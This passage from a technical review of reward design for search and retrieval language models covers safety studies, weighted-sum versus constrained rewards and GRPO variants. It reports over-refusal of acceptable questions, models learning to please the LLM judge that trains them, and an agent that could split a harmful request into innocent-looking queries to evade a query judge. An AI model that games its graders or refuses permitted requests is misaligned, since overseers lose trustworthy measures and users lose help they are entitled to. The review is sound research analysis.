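Wu and colleagues use the word "safety" loosely. They promise "safety and policy compliance" as a bottom-line requirement and want the model to refuse unsafe requests, but none of the nine bottom-line criteria in their reward deals with harmful content. Four cover hallucination, factual knowledge and declining when there is no evidence, three cover basic quality (such as self-contradiction), and two cover format and length. An accurate, well-sourced and well-formatted answer explaining how to hurt someone could meet all nine. When the paper describes a rival training method as unstable on "safety dimensions", it reports scores only for hallucination, basic quality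 and format.

RedNote may well block harmful content with separate filters. It also has people audit a sample of live answers every day for severe problems, including safety risks, and reports that such problems remained minimal. The live service may therefore be safe, but the experiments don't show that this reward made it safe.

Other researchers use "safety" to mean protecting the person searching. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* tested seven live AI search services and found that they frequently included malicious links, even in response to innocent queries, though they were still safer than traditional search engines. The *SafeSearch* testing framework, which is unrelated to the training method of the same name described below, checks whether unreliable search results, such as misinformation or pages with hidden commands for the model, lead search agents to produce unsafe output. In the studies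 that follow, the risk usually comes from users asking for something harmful.

### Whether retrieval makes a model less safe

Retrieval can make a model's answers less safe, even when the source is Wikipedia. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%.

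Harmful documents account for little of this increase. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the rest. A perfect filter for harmful documents would therefore have reduced its overall rate only from 9.2% to about 7.9%.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it turned an article about how police use GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. It also added knowledge from memory, although it was instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse bare questions, and that a request to summarise documents looks too different for that training to apply. Giving the model more documents made the problem worse.

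Three models were exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained very safe, giving unsafe answers to 0.7% of questions when the documents were harmless. Retrieval made little difference to Zephyr because it was already so unsafe. Gemma-7B probably looked safe only because it was bad at using documents, since it refused 22.2% of harmless test questions, while every other model refused less than 5%.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the effect of harmful information from that of a longer prompt. It used 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and varied the documents each model received. The table shows how often the model gave the harmful answer correctly.

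| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model gave the harmful answer far more often when the documents contained it. Three safety classifiers also voted on whether each response was harmful, and by this measure every model gave harmful responses most often with those documents. Compared with no documents, documents on the same topic made harmful responses more common from Qwen and slightly more common from Phi, while the other three models' rates stayed about the same or fell. All five models were safest with random documents, so a longer prompt alone does not make responses more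 harmful.

The low figures for random documents don't necessarily mean that the models behaved well. A model may decline only because it can't find the answer, in which case it would comply once the retriever improved. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore distinguish between refusals where the model is unwilling to answer and those where it is unable to.

The two studies seem to disagree about harmless documents because they tested different kinds of requests. An and colleagues included requests for misleading text and for tailored legal or financial advice, and a harmless article can supply plenty of material for both. For example, one model used an article on countering climate-change denial to write a speech promoting denial. *RAG-Safety-Bench* leaves out such writing tasks and specialised advice, and tests requests for facts that its same-topic documents lack by design.

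The results may also depend on the choice of judge. An and colleagues used only Llama Guard 2, a classifier that could misclassify a harmless summary of a dangerous subject as unsafe. There would have been fewer such errors when the models were given no documents, because the safer models then refused nearly everything.

### Training search agents for correct answers alone

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2026) trained two search agents on 79,168 ordinary questions, rewarding correct answers, then tested them on three sets of harmful requests. RRB and StrongREJECT contain mostly direct requests, while WildTeaming contains requests disguised with role play and similar tricks. The table shows the share of harmful responses from Qwen-2.5-7B and its exact match on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

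| System | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Model that always retrieves once | 44.3% | 51.0% | 87.3% | 48.8% |
| Search agent, untrained | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| Search agent trained for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| Search agent trained with SafeSearch | 6.7% | 3.3% | 15.6% | 54.9% |

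Training for correct answers increased harmful responses on all three sets, although it was meant only to teach the agent to answer ordinary questions. The agent learned to search more often, including for harmful requests. Harmful responses increased more for the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, from 39.8% to 51.4% on RRB and from 52.7% to 63.5% on StrongREJECT.

For the larger model, though, most of the increase came from giving it search. That effect may not hold for better models. An untrained agent built on Qwen-2.5-14B was about as safe as the same model without search. On RRB, 11.8% of the agent's responses were harmful, compared with 10.5% without search, and on StrongREJECT the rates were 7.9% and 8.8%. The prompts also told every system to support "ANY user instruction", which probably made all of them more compliant than a commercial service would be.

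### Adding safety to the reward

SafeSearch mixes the ordinary questions with 12,204 harmful requests. Ordinary questions still earn a reward for the correct answer. For harmful requests, an LLM judge gives an unsafe answer −1.5 and a safe one between 1 and 4 for helpfulness, where 1 is a flat refusal and 3 could be a useful alternative. The same model also judges each search query, giving +1 for a safe one and −3.5 for an unsafe one. If $s$ is the answer's score and $v_t$ the score of query $t$, the reward is

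$$r = 0.5\Big(s + 0.01\sum_t 0.9^{\,t-1}\, v_t\Big)$$

This is a weighted sum, the kind of reward that the next section examines. (The formula leaves out a small penalty for bad formatting.)

With the larger model, SafeSearch cut harmful responses by 79%, 91% and 82% on the three test sets compared with the agent trained only for correct answers. With the smaller model, the reductions were 72%, 76% and 45%, so the paper's claim of over 70% on all three sets holds only for the larger one. The smaller agent still gave harmful responses to 48.9% of the disguised requests.

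With safety training, the larger agent's exact match was unchanged on TriviaQA and slightly higher on HotpotQA (39.8% against 38.3%) and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 hard questions (40.8% against 38.7%). These differences are too small to show an improvement, but safety training evidently didn't reduce accuracy much. SafeSearch doesn't reward the agent for supporting its answers with evidence, and the paper doesn't measure that support, so the agent may have become safer without becoming better grounded.

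GPT-OSS-20B both supplied the rewards and scored the results. Its safety labels matched the researchers' on 89.1% of 192 hand-labelled examples. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored the larger agents and rated 7.2%, 5.9% and 15.7% of SafeSearch's answers harmful, so the gain in safety doesn't depend on using GPT-OSS-20B as the judge.

The gain in helpfulness seems to depend on which model judges the answers. GPT-OSS-20B gave SafeSearch's safe answers to StrongREJECT an average helpfulness score of 2.62, against 2.24 for the agent trained only for correct answers. Claude gave both agents 2.04, and on RRB it scored SafeSearch slightly lower than the other agent. SafeSearch may have learned to write answers that score well with GPT-OSS-20B, the judge used in its training.

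The judge's definition of "unsafe" is also broad enough to cover specialised medical, legal and financial advice, and the judge is instructed to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. SafeSearch applies these rules only to the harmful requests. A health search service that applied them to every query would train its model to withhold sound advice.

Zhan and colleagues checked for unnecessary refusals with 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of acceptable questions that sound dangerous. SafeSearch refused 12.1% of them, compared with 1.0% for the agent trained only for correct answers. Some refusals were mild. For example, SafeSearch declined a question about harmless compounds that would imitate a dangerous reaction in a video, but offered safe alternatives. Without the helpfulness score in the reward, the refusal rate rose to 27.3%.

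### Judging the search queries as well as the answer

A dangerous search can still end in a safe answer. The table applies SafeSearch's formula to three invented attempts at the same harmful request, each with one query. Safe answers score 3 for helpfulness.

| What the agent does | Reward for the answer alone | Reward including the query |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for a safe alternative and suggests it | 1.5 | 1.505 |
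| Searches for harmful instructions, finds none and suggests a safe alternative | 1.5 | 1.4825 |
| Searches for harmful instructions and repeats them | −0.75 | −0.7675 |

The second attempt turned out well only because the search failed. Rewarding only the answer would reinforce the second query as much as the first, but with a better retriever the second query could lead to the third result. SafeSearch also assigns the query's score to the end of the query, so the training signal identifies which step was at fault.

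In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for effective ways to discriminate. An agent trained without the query reward searched for common methods of discrimination and gave a harmful answer based on what it found. The full SafeSearch agent instead searched for ways to combat discrimination and described those. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) also scores refusals, answer safety and query safety on separate scales.

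The query judge receives only the query text, which limits what it can detect. A sociology student might also search for "common methods of discrimination", and an agent could split a harmful request into several innocent-looking queries and earn a reward for each.

Zhan and colleagues tested the query and helpfulness rewards by removing them from the training of the larger agent.

| Reward on harmful requests | Harmful, RRB | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildTeaming | Helpfulness, StrongREJECT | Searched, StrongREJECT |
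|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeSearch | 6.7% | 3.3% | 15.6% | 2.62 | 4.9% |
| Without the query reward | 10.2% | 9.5% | 23.8% | 2.36 | 27.9% |
| Without helpfulness | 5.8% | 6.3% | 10.1% | 1.95 | 19.9% |
| Without either | 4.8% | 2.7% | 5.9% | 1.83 | 1.4% |

The simplest reward, which depends only on whether the answer is safe, produced the fewest harmful responses but also the least helpful ones. Adding the query reward made the agent safer on all three sets when the reward included helpfulness, but less safe on all three when it didn't.

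Zhan and colleagues attribute the second result to the query reward encouraging safe searches and fuller answers, which carry some risk. The search rates fit this explanation, since the share of StrongREJECT requests on which the agent searched rose from 1.4% to 19.9%. But with helpfulness in the reward, adding the query reward reduced searching from 27.9% to 4.9%. In the full system, the query reward seems to have taught the agent mainly not to search when a request is harmful.

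Removing the query reward nearly tripled harmful responses on StrongREJECT. This is surprising because changing one query from unsafe to safe adds at most 0.0225 to the total reward, while one more point of helpfulness adds 0.5. Every positive weight tested for the query reward did better than zero, so the effect is probably not a fluke, but the experiment would be worth repeating with other models.

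Filtering at answer time helped much less. Blocking unsafe queries from the agent trained only for correct answers lowered its rate of harmful responses by two to five percentage points, and removing unsafe documents lowered it by less than two. This agrees with An and colleagues' finding that a model can give harmful answers from harmless documents. Unsafe queries therefore seem to matter more as a sign that the agent is about to respond harmfully, which training can correct, than as a source of harmful text.

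### Safety as compliance in an advertising service

Companies also use "safety" to mean compliance with their own rules. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG*, describe a customer-service system at Tencent that answers advertisers' questions about accounts, procedures and advertising policy. A made-up link or a misstated rule can cost a customer money. They trained the model with GRPO on 1,000 examples, using the reward

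$$R = R_{\text{faithfulness}} + R_{\text{style}} + 2R_{\text{safety}} + 2R_{\text{links}}$$

An LLM judge gives the first three scores. For faithfulness, the judge compares the answer with both a reference answer and the retrieved material, so this score mixes correctness with support. Safety means following platform policy and regulations. A program checks each link and accepts it if it appears in the retrieved documents, or if it begins with an approved address and the page loads.

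Human experts rated the system's answers to 3,000 questions. With improved retrieval, about 14 answers (0.47%) contained hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning, compared with about 4 (0.13%) after reinforcement learning. With ordinary retrieval, the counts were about 35 and 5, so most of the reduction came from switching to reinforcement learning. The researchers also removed each part of the reward in turn.

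| Training | Accuracy (0–10) | Safety (0–10) | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.88 | 9.84 | 0.48% |
| Full reward | 8.24 | 9.98 | 0.15% |
| Without faithfulness | 3.26 | 9.99 | 0.00% |
| Without style | 8.20 | 9.96 | 0.17% |
| Without safety | 8.29 | 9.62 | 0.56% |
| Without links | 8.10 | 9.90 | 0.63% |

When trained without the faithfulness reward, the model produced no hallucinations and had the highest safety score, but its accuracy fell sharply. It most likely learned to write polite, clear answers that contained very little information. A company that monitored only safety and hallucinations would have rated this model its best.

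Removing the safety reward nearly quadrupled hallucinations, which suggests that safety and factual accuracy overlap heavily in this setting. If an answer misstates an advertising rule, the error is also a compliance problem. The test provides little evidence about harmful requests, since even the base model scored 9.84 for safety.

Training also made the model follow its documents more closely when they contradicted common knowledge. Its score on a public test of this behavior rose from 57.9% to 64.4%. The behavior is more suitable for a service that answers from its own rulebook than for one that searches the open web.

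In a two-week live test on half the traffic, the share of answers that users liked rose from 0.21% to 0.27%, and the share they disliked fell from 0.26% to 0.14%. Made-up links fell from 0.0041% to 0.0003%, while the wait for the first word rose from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds. The baseline used a different model and simpler retrieval, so these gains can't be credited to the reward alone. In the paper's live test of the new retrieval module, likes rose by the same amount and dislikes fell to 0.18%. The deployed system also filters out policy violations and made-up links before users see them.

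The link check suits a company that controls its own documents. On the open web, if the retriever found a phishing page, a link to it would pass because its address would appear in the retrieved documents. A genuine link would also pass, even if its page didn't support the accompanying sentence.

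## Weighted sums and constraints: prices and limits

SafeSearch and Tencent's customer-service system both add up separate scores, each times a fixed weight. This weighted sum is the simplest way to turn several goals into the one number that GRPO needs:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

A weighted sum lets the model trade any goal, including factual support, for any other. The main alternative is to constrain one quantity, such as the rate of unsupported claims, and maximise another within that limit.

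### Each weight is a price

Suppose a user asks how to visit the Bob Marley Museum. One answer makes four claims, all supported by the retrieved pages. Another makes the same four and adds that parking is free, which no page mentions. Support is the share of an answer's claims that the pages back up. The usefulness scores are invented.

| Answer | Support | Usefulness | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.75 and 0.25 |
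|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four supported claims | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| The same, plus free parking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With equal weights, training favours the answer with the unsupported claim. With three quarters of the weight on support, it favours the other one. In general, an unsupported claim raises the reward whenever

$$\Delta_{\text{usefulness}} > \frac{w_{\text{support}}}{w_{\text{usefulness}}} \times \Delta_{\text{support}}$$

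where the two $\Delta$ are the usefulness gained and the support lost. The claim about parking costs 0.2 in support, so it has to add more than 0.2 in usefulness under the first weights and more than 0.6 under the second. It adds 0.3. A higher weight on support raises the price of an unsupported claim but never forbids one.

The penalty for an unsupported claim also depends on how the developer measures support. Adding one unsupported claim to 19 supported ones lowers the supported share by 0.05, so under the second set of weights, a gain of 0.15 in usefulness is enough to offset the penalty. A reward based on shares therefore penalizes each unsupported claim less in a long answer than in a short one. Counting unsupported claims instead would remove this difference, but it would make long answers riskier.

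Published rewards can imply odd trade-offs. In one of their comparison systems, Tan and colleagues gave a weight of 0.5 each to citing the supporting documents and to answering correctly. A wrong answer that cites all the right documents then earns 0.5, the same as a right answer that cites none. A reward's weight can also be a poor guide to its effect in training. The query reward for Zhan and colleagues' agent was tiny but had a large effect on the agent's safety.

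Wu and colleagues chose a gate for RedNote's model partly because they expected a plain weighted sum to cause a "seesaw effect", in which the model raises the easy scores, such as those for length, while factual consistency falls.

### Which trade-offs weights can reach

A common objection to weighted sums is that some good compromises are out of their reach, whatever the weights. This is true of a single fixed choice. Suppose a developer has to pick one of three ways of writing answers (with invented scores again):

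| Style | Support | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Middling | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Expansive | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The middling style is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option improves one score without lowering the other. With weight $w$ on support and $1-w$ on usefulness, the bare style scores $0.2 + 0.8w$, the expansive one $1 - 0.8w$, and the middling one always 0.55. At $w = 0.5$ the two extremes both score 0.6, and at any other weight one of them scores more, so no weight makes the middling style the best choice. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) similarly distinguishes the Pareto front, which contains all Pareto optimal options, from the convex hull, which contains those that are best under some weights.

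The objection fails as a general claim about language models, because they choose their answers at random. A model that writes half its answers in the bare style and half in the expansive style averages 0.6 on both scores, which beats the middling style on both. By changing the proportions, it can reach any point on the line between the two. The set of attainable averages is therefore convex, and every Pareto-optimal point of a convex set is the best choice under some weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to this result for deterministic policies and cites earlier work that proves it for randomised ones.

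A developer might still prefer the middling style, because under the mixture half of all users get an answer in which four out of five claims have no support. The good average doesn't help those users, which is a reason not to judge a system by averages, however the developer combines the scores.

In practice, the mix of styles is hard to control with weights, as Qiu and colleagues also note. At $w = 0.51$ the best policy is always to write in the bare style, and at $w = 0.49$ it is always to write in the expansive one. At exactly 0.5 every mixture of the two scores the same, so the weights can't specify a particular mixture.

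The KL penalty smooths this jump, though not by much. Under the formula for the ideal penalised model given earlier, a model that starts with equal odds of either extreme ends up with odds for the bare style of

$$e^{\,1.6\,(w - 0.5)/\beta}$$

With RedNote's coefficient of $\beta = 0.01$, the model produces the bare style 83% of the time at a weight of 0.51 and 99.97% of the time at a weight of 0.55. GRPO normalises its rewards, so the real figures would differ, but a small error in the weights can have large effects. The right weights also shift during training, as the model gets better at one goal than at another.

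Qiu and colleagues prefer a rule called Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible score on each goal. With equal weights and a best possible score of 1 on both goals, the larger shortfall before weighting is 0.8 for each extreme, 0.45 for the middling style and 0.4 for the even mixture of the extremes. The rule therefore selects the middling style if the developer must pick one style, and the even mixture if the model can mix them, while a weighted sum can't single out either. Qiu and colleagues' results are theoretical and concern small, well-defined decision problems, so they don't show how the rule would work with a language model and an LLM judge.

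### What GRPO does to the sum

Another problem is that GRPO can push equally hard towards an answer that is better in one way and an answer that is better in two. For example, a group might have two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, one for support and one for usefulness. If the first answer fails both and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second answer earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1.

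Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose to normalise each reward within the group first and add the results afterwards. The second answer then has an advantage of +1 in the first case and +2 in the second. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. (The paper gives 0.71 and 1.41 in place of 1 and 2 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

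The paper also claims that this provides a training signal for groups in which every answer has the same total. Its example is three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each reward gives non-zero advantages, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and the group still provides no training signal.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics, programming and calling software tools. In the mathematics runs, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. AIME and AMC are sets of competition problems.

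| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct tool calls | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, correct on AIME | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, too long on AIME | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, correct on AMC | 84.5% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, too long on AMC | 33.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

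GDPO usually did better than GRPO, although the paper's word "consistently" overstates this. GRPO was slightly more accurate in several comparisons, including the one on AMC in the table. On AIME, both methods left the 7-billion-parameter model less accurate than before training, because it gave up some correct answers to make its answers shorter.

A simpler remedy, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, also separates the two cases above, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way got the required format right 0% of the time.

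The experiment on weights matters more for search. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, expecting the length reward to influence the model less. The first two reductions hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit on AIME, and only the last had a clear effect. The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and in the training runs the paper plots, the model maximised it within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO. In a search system, rewards for format and brevity are easier to earn than the reward for factual support, so moderate changes to the weights may have just as little effect there.

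*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent for question answering. GDPO normalises each reward separately, which may be risky when an unreliable judge supplies the support score. If the judge flags four answers in a group of 16, each flagged answer has an advantage of −1.7 on support, but if it flags only one, that answer has −3.9. As unsupported claims become rarer during training, a larger share of the judge's flags are false alarms, so each flag has a larger effect as it becomes less reliable. Adding the rewards before normalising would reduce this problem, because the denominator would also include the spread of the other scores.

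### From a price to a limit

It is hard to say whether support should weigh 0.6 or 0.7, but a search company may well have a view on how many unsupported claims it can tolerate. A constraint lets it state that directly. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average usefulness of a model $\pi$, $V(\pi)$ its rate of unsupported claims and $d$ the limit, say 5%. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; U(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\pi) \le d$$

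Gradient-based training can't easily handle a rule of this kind, so developers turn it into a sum. The Lagrangian adds a term with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = U(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V(\pi) - d\big)$$

If an opponent chooses $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible, the model that does best against that opponent is the most useful one within the limit. When a model's rate is above the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make $L$ as negative as it likes by raising $\lambda$. When the rate is below the limit, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $U(\pi)$. When the rate is exactly at the limit, any $\lambda$ gives $U(\pi)$.

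For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant and doesn't affect which model is best. What remains is $U(\pi) - \lambda V(\pi)$, which is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on usefulness and $-\lambda$ on unsupported claims. Training alternates between improving the model under the current weight and adjusting the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V - d)\big)$$

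where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises for as long as the model breaks the limit and falls when it is within it.

Take $d = 5\%$, $\eta = 10$ and a starting weight of 1, with invented measurements:

| Step | Weight in use | Measured rate | Adjustment | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 11% | 10 × 0.06 = +0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 8% | 10 × 0.03 = +0.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 4% | 10 × (−0.01) = −0.1 | 1.8 |

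If one of an answer's ten claims is unsupported, the penalty is $0.1\lambda$, which is 0.10 at the start and 0.16 after the first adjustment. If that claim adds 0.15 to usefulness, including it raises the weighted sum at the start but lowers it after the adjustment.

A constraint is therefore a way of finding the weight and adjusting it as the model changes. If the weight settles at 1.8, fixing it at 1.8 from the start would have given the same optimum. A constraint also allows unsupported claims up to its limit, so if they add to usefulness, a model with a 5% limit will tend towards a rate of 5%.

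The argument assumes that the order of the two choices doesn't matter, so that adjusting the weight and the model in turn reaches the same solution as the original problem. According to *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), this holds under Slater-type conditions, which require that some model stays strictly within the limit. A search model can always do that by abstaining, because an abstention contains no unsupported claims. But if the usefulness score doesn't penalise abstention enough, the model could learn to abstain too often. A real language model also can't represent every possible policy, and *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) proves that the gap between the original and reordered problems depends mainly on how far the model falls short of doing so.

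### A limit of zero

If the limit is zero, no model can go below it. The adjustment $\eta(V - 0)$ is never negative, so $\lambda$ never falls, and each remaining unsupported claim raises it further.

In the extreme, the result is a lexicographic ordering, which ranks answers by support first and by usefulness only when support is tied. An answer with a support score of 1.00 and a usefulness score of 0.1 then ranks above one with scores of 0.99 and 0.9. This ordering has two awkward consequences, though it seems to suit a service that promises never to invent anything.

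First, as the penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer grows, the threshold for answering derived earlier, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, approaches 100%, so in the limit the model should abstain unless it is certain.

Second, tiny differences in the support score decide which answer gets the higher reward, even when those differences are only noise from the judge. GRPO makes this worse because, with a very large $\lambda$, the advantages in a group depend almost entirely on support whenever support scores differ at all. Usefulness counts only if every answer in the group has exactly the same support score. Such ties are common enough with yes-or-no support scores for usefulness to get some training, but they would be rare with graded scores from a judge.

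A milder version requires the first goal only to reach a threshold before the second counts, so the first goal again acts as a constraint. But applying such a rule one step at a time can produce a worse plan than necessary. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent discards actions that miss a threshold on the first goal and picks the fastest of the rest. The resulting plan is worse on average than another available plan. A search agent that checked each search against a separate threshold could have the same problem.

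### Constrained training so far

Constraints came into language-model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns a reward from people's choices between answers. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, separated preferences about helpfulness from preferences about harm and trained one model to score each. A harm score of zero or below meant "safe". Training then maximised helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below zero, with a Lagrangian multiplier adjusted during training. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this problem to test a new algorithm.

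In the same year, Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to counter reward hacking. For rewards made of several components, they set a threshold for each component and used the multipliers to adjust the weights, so that training would not push any component too far.

Both came before GRPO was in general use. *ConstrainedSQL* combined GRPO with multiplier updates for models that translate questions into database queries. The most thorough study is *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026). They score each constraint as 1 if an answer breaks it and 0 if it doesn't, so the limit is the share of answers that may break it.

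Like Liu and colleagues, they found that it matters whether GRPO normalises rewards before or after combining them. If it normalises the combined reward, changing one multiplier also changes the shared denominator, and therefore the strength of every other term. So they normalise each score separately and then apply the multipliers.

Summing the parts before normalising also has merit, because dividing the whole sum by one number preserves the balance between its parts within a group, whereas normalising each part separately changes it. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. This would be a drawback with fixed weights, but here $\lambda$ keeps adjusting until the measured rate meets the limit, so its exact meaning as a weight matters less.

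Their first test was a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. When they normalised the combined reward, violations fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they normalised separately, training was more stable across five runs and the agent used the violations allowed by the limits.

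The second test was simulated driving. The table shows results on real scenes, with separate normalisation except where stated. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Overall score | No at-fault collision | Stayed on the drivable area | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.651 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Equal weights | 0.490 | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 |
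| Tuned weights | 0.623 | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Constraints, combined reward normalised | 0.743 | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Constraints | 0.774 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |

With fixed weights, the model learned to make faster progress and leave the road more often, even when staying on the drivable area had 80% of the weight. The constraints reversed this but reduced progress somewhat. The limit was 1% for each kind of violation, but on scenes harder than those used in training, the best version had at-fault collisions in 4.3% and left the drivable area in 7.2%. A limit that holds in training may therefore not hold on new queries. An older constrained method, which trains a second model to estimate the baseline, did slightly better on synthetic scenes (0.536 against 0.516).

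The third test, which used the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, is the closest to search. Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and treated correctness, format and a valid whole-number answer as constraints.

| Size of model | GDPO, correct | Constrained GRPO, correct | GDPO, tokens | Constrained GRPO, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 62.9% | 71.2% | 297 | 293 |
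| 3 billion | 77.0% | 80.2% | 330 | 350 |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 88.7% | 127 | 257 |

The largest GDPO model wrote answers half as long and got twice as many wrong. This shows the harm that poorly chosen weights can do, but it doesn't show that every choice of weights would have failed. A higher weight on correctness might have closed much of the gap.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies Constrained GRPO to agents that make clinical decisions. The paper notes that the method gives no hard guarantee of meeting the safety constraint, so it reports the safety levels the agents reached.

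Nobody seems to have published a test of a constrained variant of GRPO on search answers. Existing tests mostly involve violations that a program can detect, such as a car leaving the road or an answer that isn't a whole number. It is still unclear whether the method would keep unsupported claims below a limit when a language model has to detect them.

### What a limit on the average lets through

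Suppose one query in 10,000 asks about the dose of a particular medicine, and every claim in the model's answer is unsupported. If answers are about equally long, this raises the overall rate of unsupported claims by 0.01 percentage points. A service with a measured rate of 4.9% meets a 5% limit with or without that answer. Training is also unlikely to fix the answer, because only about one in twenty batches of 500 queries would contain the question. A wrong dose also counts the same as a wrong opening year in this rate.

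Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a harm score of −10 and another has +5, so the average is −2.5 and the model meets *Safe RLHF*'s requirement even though the second answer is unsafe. They also started from a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training it further with the limit on the average did not make it safer.

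Their remedy replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so that only violations count. The two answers then score 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5, and the model fails. The same idea works for unsupported claims. Under a 5% limit on the average share of unsupported claims, 19 fully supported answers can offset one of the same length that is entirely unsupported. If we instead average only the amount by which each answer exceeds 5%, the unsupported answer adds 95 points and the others add nothing, so the average excess is 4.75 points instead of zero. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the number of unsafe answers fell with this change.

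However, this approach may make the model overcautious, because the average excess can never be negative and so the multiplier can only rise, as it does with a limit of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) limits the average instead, arguing that a limit on every answer would make training brittle. It replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average exceeds the limit. As a middle course, a search company could set separate limits for health, money and everything else, each with its own multiplier. It could then train on a higher proportion of dangerous queries than users send.

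Even a well-chosen limit applies only to what the judge measures. Suppose the judge is wrong about 8.12% of claims, the error rate of RedNote's judge for hallucinated claims, whether or not they are supported. If the true rate of unsupported claims is $v$, the measured rate is

$$0.0812 + 0.8376\,v$$

A model that never made an unsupported claim would still have a measured rate of 8.12% and break a 5% limit. The multiplier would keep rising, and the model could satisfy the limit only by abstaining or by making claims that the judge is unusually likely to pass. If the limit were 10%, a model that just met it would have a true rate of about 2.2%. A judge that never raised a false alarm but missed 40% of unsupported claims would underestimate the rate, so a measured 5% would mean a true rate of 8.3%.

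A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them, but only while those rates stay the same. A rising multiplier makes them more likely to change, because it increases the reward for exploiting any weakness in the judge. A fixed weight would at least keep that incentive constant.

The update for $\lambda$ needs only one rate per step, not a score for every answer, so people could measure it by checking a random sample. With 400 claims and a true rate of 5%, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points, small enough to show whether the model is far over its limit. This wouldn't repair a faulty judge, which would still score individual answers. But if the rate people measured stayed high while the judge's measured rate fell, the developer would know the model was learning to satisfy the judge.

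## Gates: making one score decide how much the others count

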